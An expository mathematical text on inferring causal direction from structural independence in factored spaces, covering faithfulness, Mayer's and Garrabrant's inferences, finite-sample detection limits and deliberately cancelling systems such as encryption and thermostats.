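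This extends to all accidental independences at once. A finite space has finitely many variables, up to renaming their values. The two-coin space has 15, so there are at most 15³ = 3,375 statements of the form "X and Y are independent given Z". A union of finitely many sets of volume zero also has volume zero. So if we draw the factor probabilities at random from a distribution with a density, then with probability one the resulting distribution has no accidental independences.

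Researchers make an assumption of this kind when they infer causes from data. In the classical method, as Mayer describes it, they list all the independences between the nodes and look for the graphs whose d-separations match them exactly. This assumes the Markov condition, that d-separated nodes are independent, and its converse, faithfulness, that independent nodes are d-separated. The counterpart of faithfulness for factored spaces is the assumption that every observed independence is structural.

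The volume argument supports this assumption only if nothing favours the exceptional probabilities. A coin, for example, is close to fair because its two sides are nearly the same, not because someone drew its bias at random. Similarly, for most genes, a parent passes on each of their two copies with a probability very close to one half. Which copy the first child inherits is therefore almost independent of whether the second child inherits the same one, although the histories of these two variables overlap.

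### From an independence to a causal direction

In Mayer's example of causal discovery, we observe two variables, V₁ and V₂, and find that V₁ is independent of V₁ + V₂. For instance, suppose a tank holds U₂ litres of water in the morning. A household draws V₁ litres during the day, regardless of the morning level, and V₂ = U₂ − V₁ litres are left in the evening. An observer who records only V₁ and V₂ finds that V₁ is independent of their sum, which is the morning level, and correctly concludes that the amount drawn affects the amount left.

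The general lemma behind this covers any operation ∗ under which the possible values form a group, such as addition of real numbers or ⊕ on bits. The lemma relies on being able to undo the operation.

**If V₁ is structurally independent of V₁ ∗ V₂, then H(V₁) lies within H(V₂).**

The proof is the same as the earlier one for sums. We can recover V₁ from V₁ ∗ V₂ by undoing V₂, so every factor in H(V₁) is in H(V₁ ∗ V₂) or in H(V₂). Structural independence rules out the first case, so every factor in H(V₁) is in H(V₂).

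If V₁ also depends on its own noise, it is an ancestor of V₂. The full inference needs the following assumptions:

- V₁ and V₂ are named variables of an acyclic SCM with independent noise, in which each noise variable enters only one structural function. The SCM may contain other named variables that we don't observe.
- V₁ depends on its own noise. Mayer's lemma about ancestors assumes this for every named variable, but the proof uses it only for V₁.
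- One can recover V₁ from V₂ and the combination of the two.
- The independence is structural. Mayer expresses this by saying that the distribution is in "general position".
- We know the true distribution, not just a sample from it.

To see why we must be able to recover V₁, suppose we used the maximum of the two variables instead of their sum. Let V₁ be 0 or 1 and V₂ be 2 or 3, with no connection between them. The maximum is always V₂, so V₁ is structurally independent of it even though V₁ has no effect on V₂.

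It matters whether V₁ has its own noise, because V₁ and V₂ may have a hidden common cause. For example, sea level falls by about one centimetre for each hectopascal that air pressure rises. Suppose this relation is exact, and let V₁ be the reading of a perfect barometer, V₂ the sea level and V₃ the air pressure, all measured from their averages. Then V₁ = V₃ and V₂ = U₂ − V₃, where U₂ covers the tides and the wind and is independent of the pressure. The sum V₁ + V₂ equals U₂, so it is structurally independent of V₁, even though the barometer doesn't affect the sea level. If the barometer had its own error, that error would enter both V₁ and the sum, and they would no longer be independent.

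### The same data with the arrow reversed

No test on the observed distribution can determine whether it is in general position. In the following two SCMs, all the noise is normally distributed with mean 0.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | V₁ → V₂ | V₂ → V₁ |
| Functions | V₁ = U₁, V₂ = U₂ − V₁ | V₂ = U₂, V₁ = U₁ − V₂/2 |
| Variances of U₁ and U₂ | 2 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Variances of V₁ and V₂ | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
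| Covariance of V₁ and V₂ | −2 | −2 |
| V₁ + V₂ | U₂ | U₁ + U₂/2 |

The variances and the covariance determine the joint distribution, so the two models produce the same data. In both, V₁ is independent of V₁ + V₂. This independence follows from the structure of the first model, but in the second it holds only because U₂ has exactly four times the variance of U₁. Every variable has its own noise in both models, so only the assumption of general position favours the first.

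That assumption lets the probabilities vary but keeps the functions fixed. If the effect in the first model were V₂ = U₂ − 0.99V₁, the sum would contain 0.01V₁, and the method would find nothing. In the tank, the coefficient is exactly −1 because the water drawn and the water left must add up to the total. Few causal relations require such an exact coefficient, and Mayer presents the example only as a toy.

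We could allow other coefficients and ask whether V₁ is independent of V₂ + aV₁ for some number a. The lemma still works if a isn't zero, because we can still recover V₁. But if V₁ and V₂ are jointly normal, dependent and not exact functions of each other, there is always such an a, and always a number b for which V₂ is independent of V₁ + bV₂. If both independences were structural, the histories of V₁ and V₂ would contain each other, so they would be equal. V₂ + aV₁ would then depend on no factor inside or outside this shared history, so it would be constant. At least one of the independences is therefore accidental, whatever the variances.

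This does not contradict the volume argument, which concerned finite spaces and a finite list of variables. Here we can choose from infinitely many combinations after seeing the data, and normal distributions are a special family. If U₁ or U₂ in a linear model with V₁ → V₂ is not normal, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem implies that no b makes V₂ independent of V₁ + bV₂, so only the true direction passes the test.

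### Garrabrant's two-variable inference

Mayer adapted the example from Garrabrant's argument about two bits, X and Y, and their parity, V = X ⊕ Y. As we saw, X comes strictly before Y if X is structurally independent of V and V is not constant. A model of these two conditions is a factored space with a map to the four possible values of (X, Y), in which both conditions hold. Garrabrant infers an order in time only if it holds in every such model, so adding further facts can't overturn the inference unless no model satisfies all the facts.

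The conclusion is weaker than Mayer's, because it concerns structural time instead of causes, and it doesn't require variables to have their own noise. The same kind of conclusion is correct for the perfect barometer. Its reading depends only on air pressure, while the sea level also depends on tides and wind, so the reading comes before the sea level in structural time.

Garrabrant's second example adds a third bit, Z, which is independent of X given Y. With nodes for X, Y and Z only, this fits X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z equally well. Garrabrant also assumes that X is independent of V, that V is independent of Z given Y, and that certain other independences fail. In every model of these facts, X comes strictly before Y and Y strictly before Z. One such model has twelve worlds, and its factors are X, V and one that sets Z to 0, sets it to 1 or makes it copy Y. Garrabrant leaves open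 whether a general procedure can decide if a given order follows from a given list of facts.

These inferences also require the independences to be structural, but splitting variables at their medians, a common statistical practice, produces accidental ones. Suppose a researcher splits people at the median height (X) and the median income (Y), so that X and Y are each 1 for exactly half of them. If 30% are above both medians, then 30% are below both, and 20% are in each mixed group. X and Y therefore match for 60% of people in each height group and 60% in each income group, so V, which records whether they match, is independent of X and also of Y. The first independence would imply that height comes before income, and the second would imply the reverse. No model fits both, so at least one of the independences must be accidental, but a researcher who tested only the first would not see the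 contradiction.

### Near misses in finite samples

From real data, we can conclude only that any dependence is too small to detect, not that it is zero. Suppose we toss the two coins 1,000 times, with a fair first coin, and use the usual 5% significance level. We will probably detect a dependence only if the probability of Z = 0 differs by more than about 0.062 between tosses with X₁ = 0 and those with X₁ = 1. This difference is 2q − 1, so we will probably miss the dependence if q is between 0.469 and 0.531. The line of volume zero becomes a band that covers 6.2% of the square. For q = 0.51, we would need about 9,600 tosses to have an even chance of detecting the dependence.

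With more variables, it becomes more likely that at least one dependence falls in such a band. If 10 dependences each had a separate 6.2% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one did would be 47%. For 50 dependences, it would be 96%. Ten variables have 45 pairs, and each pair can be tested conditional on any of 2⁸ = 256 sets of the other variables, which gives 11,520 possible tests. The results of these tests are related, so the simple calculation doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows why "probability one" provides little reassurance in practice. A single false independence can remove a true arrow, and the directions of other arrows may depend on which arrows are missing.

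More data make each band narrower, but only in proportion to the square root of the sample size. One can strengthen faithfulness by assuming that every dependence the structure allows is larger than some threshold. A large enough sample is then sufficient to distinguish the dependences from the independences. But the assumption now excludes a set of distributions with positive volume. With a threshold of 0.062, it excludes 6.2% of the possible biases of the second coin.

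The barometer example shows how an approximate independence can reverse a causal conclusion. Suppose the air pressure varies with a standard deviation of 10 hectopascals, the tides and wind move the sea with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the barometer has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 hectopascals. The barometer now has its own noise, so all the assumptions about the SCM hold, and its reading is no longer independent of the sum. But their correlation is only 0.0001, so we would need about 380 million readings for an even chance of detecting it. With an ordinary sample, we would accept the independence and conclude that the barometer moves the sea.

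### Systems that cancel effects on purpose

The volume argument is weakest for systems designed or evolved to keep one quantity from affecting another. When a message is encrypted with a random string, the encrypted text is independent of the message only if the random bits are exactly fair. This independence is accidental in the technical sense, but the designer chose the probabilities to produce it. An observer who assumed faithfulness would conclude that neither the message nor the encrypted text was computed from the other.

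A heating system cancels effects through its functions instead. Let V₁ be the outdoor temperature, V₂ the heating and V₃ the indoor temperature, all measured from their averages, with

V₁ = U₁, V₂ = −cV₁ + U₂, V₃ = V₁ + V₂ + U₃.

Then V₃ = (1−c)U₁ + U₂ + U₃. If c is exactly 1, the outdoor and indoor temperatures are independent even though the graph has the arrow V₁ → V₃, which violates faithfulness. But in the noise construction this independence is structural, as in the earlier cancellation example. Replacing d-separation with structural independence therefore removes this kind of exception, but it doesn't make the causal conclusion safer. Disjoint histories don't show that the outdoor temperature has no influence indoors, because it would affect the indoor temperature if the heating broke down.

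The reply that real regulators are imperfect works well for crude regulators but poorly for precise ones, because the dependence that a precise regulator leaves takes far more data to detect. Suppose the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and U₂ and U₃ each have one of half a degree. If the heating compensates for 98% of the outdoor changes, about 52 independent daily readings give an even chance of detecting the remaining dependence. If it compensates for 99.9%, the same chance requires about 19,000 readings, which would take more than fifty years to collect.

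Another reply is to collect data under different conditions. A structural independence survives any change in the noise probabilities, while an accidental one almost always fails if they all change arbitrarily. Changing only some of them may not be enough. In the coin example, X₁ and Z remain independent however we bias the first coin, so we must also change the second. The test fails if the system adjusts to the new conditions, as a careful user of encryption would by making the random bits fair again. It also can't detect the cancellation in the perfect heating system, which doesn't depend on the noise. We have to switch off the heating to discover that the outdoor temperature affects the indoor one.
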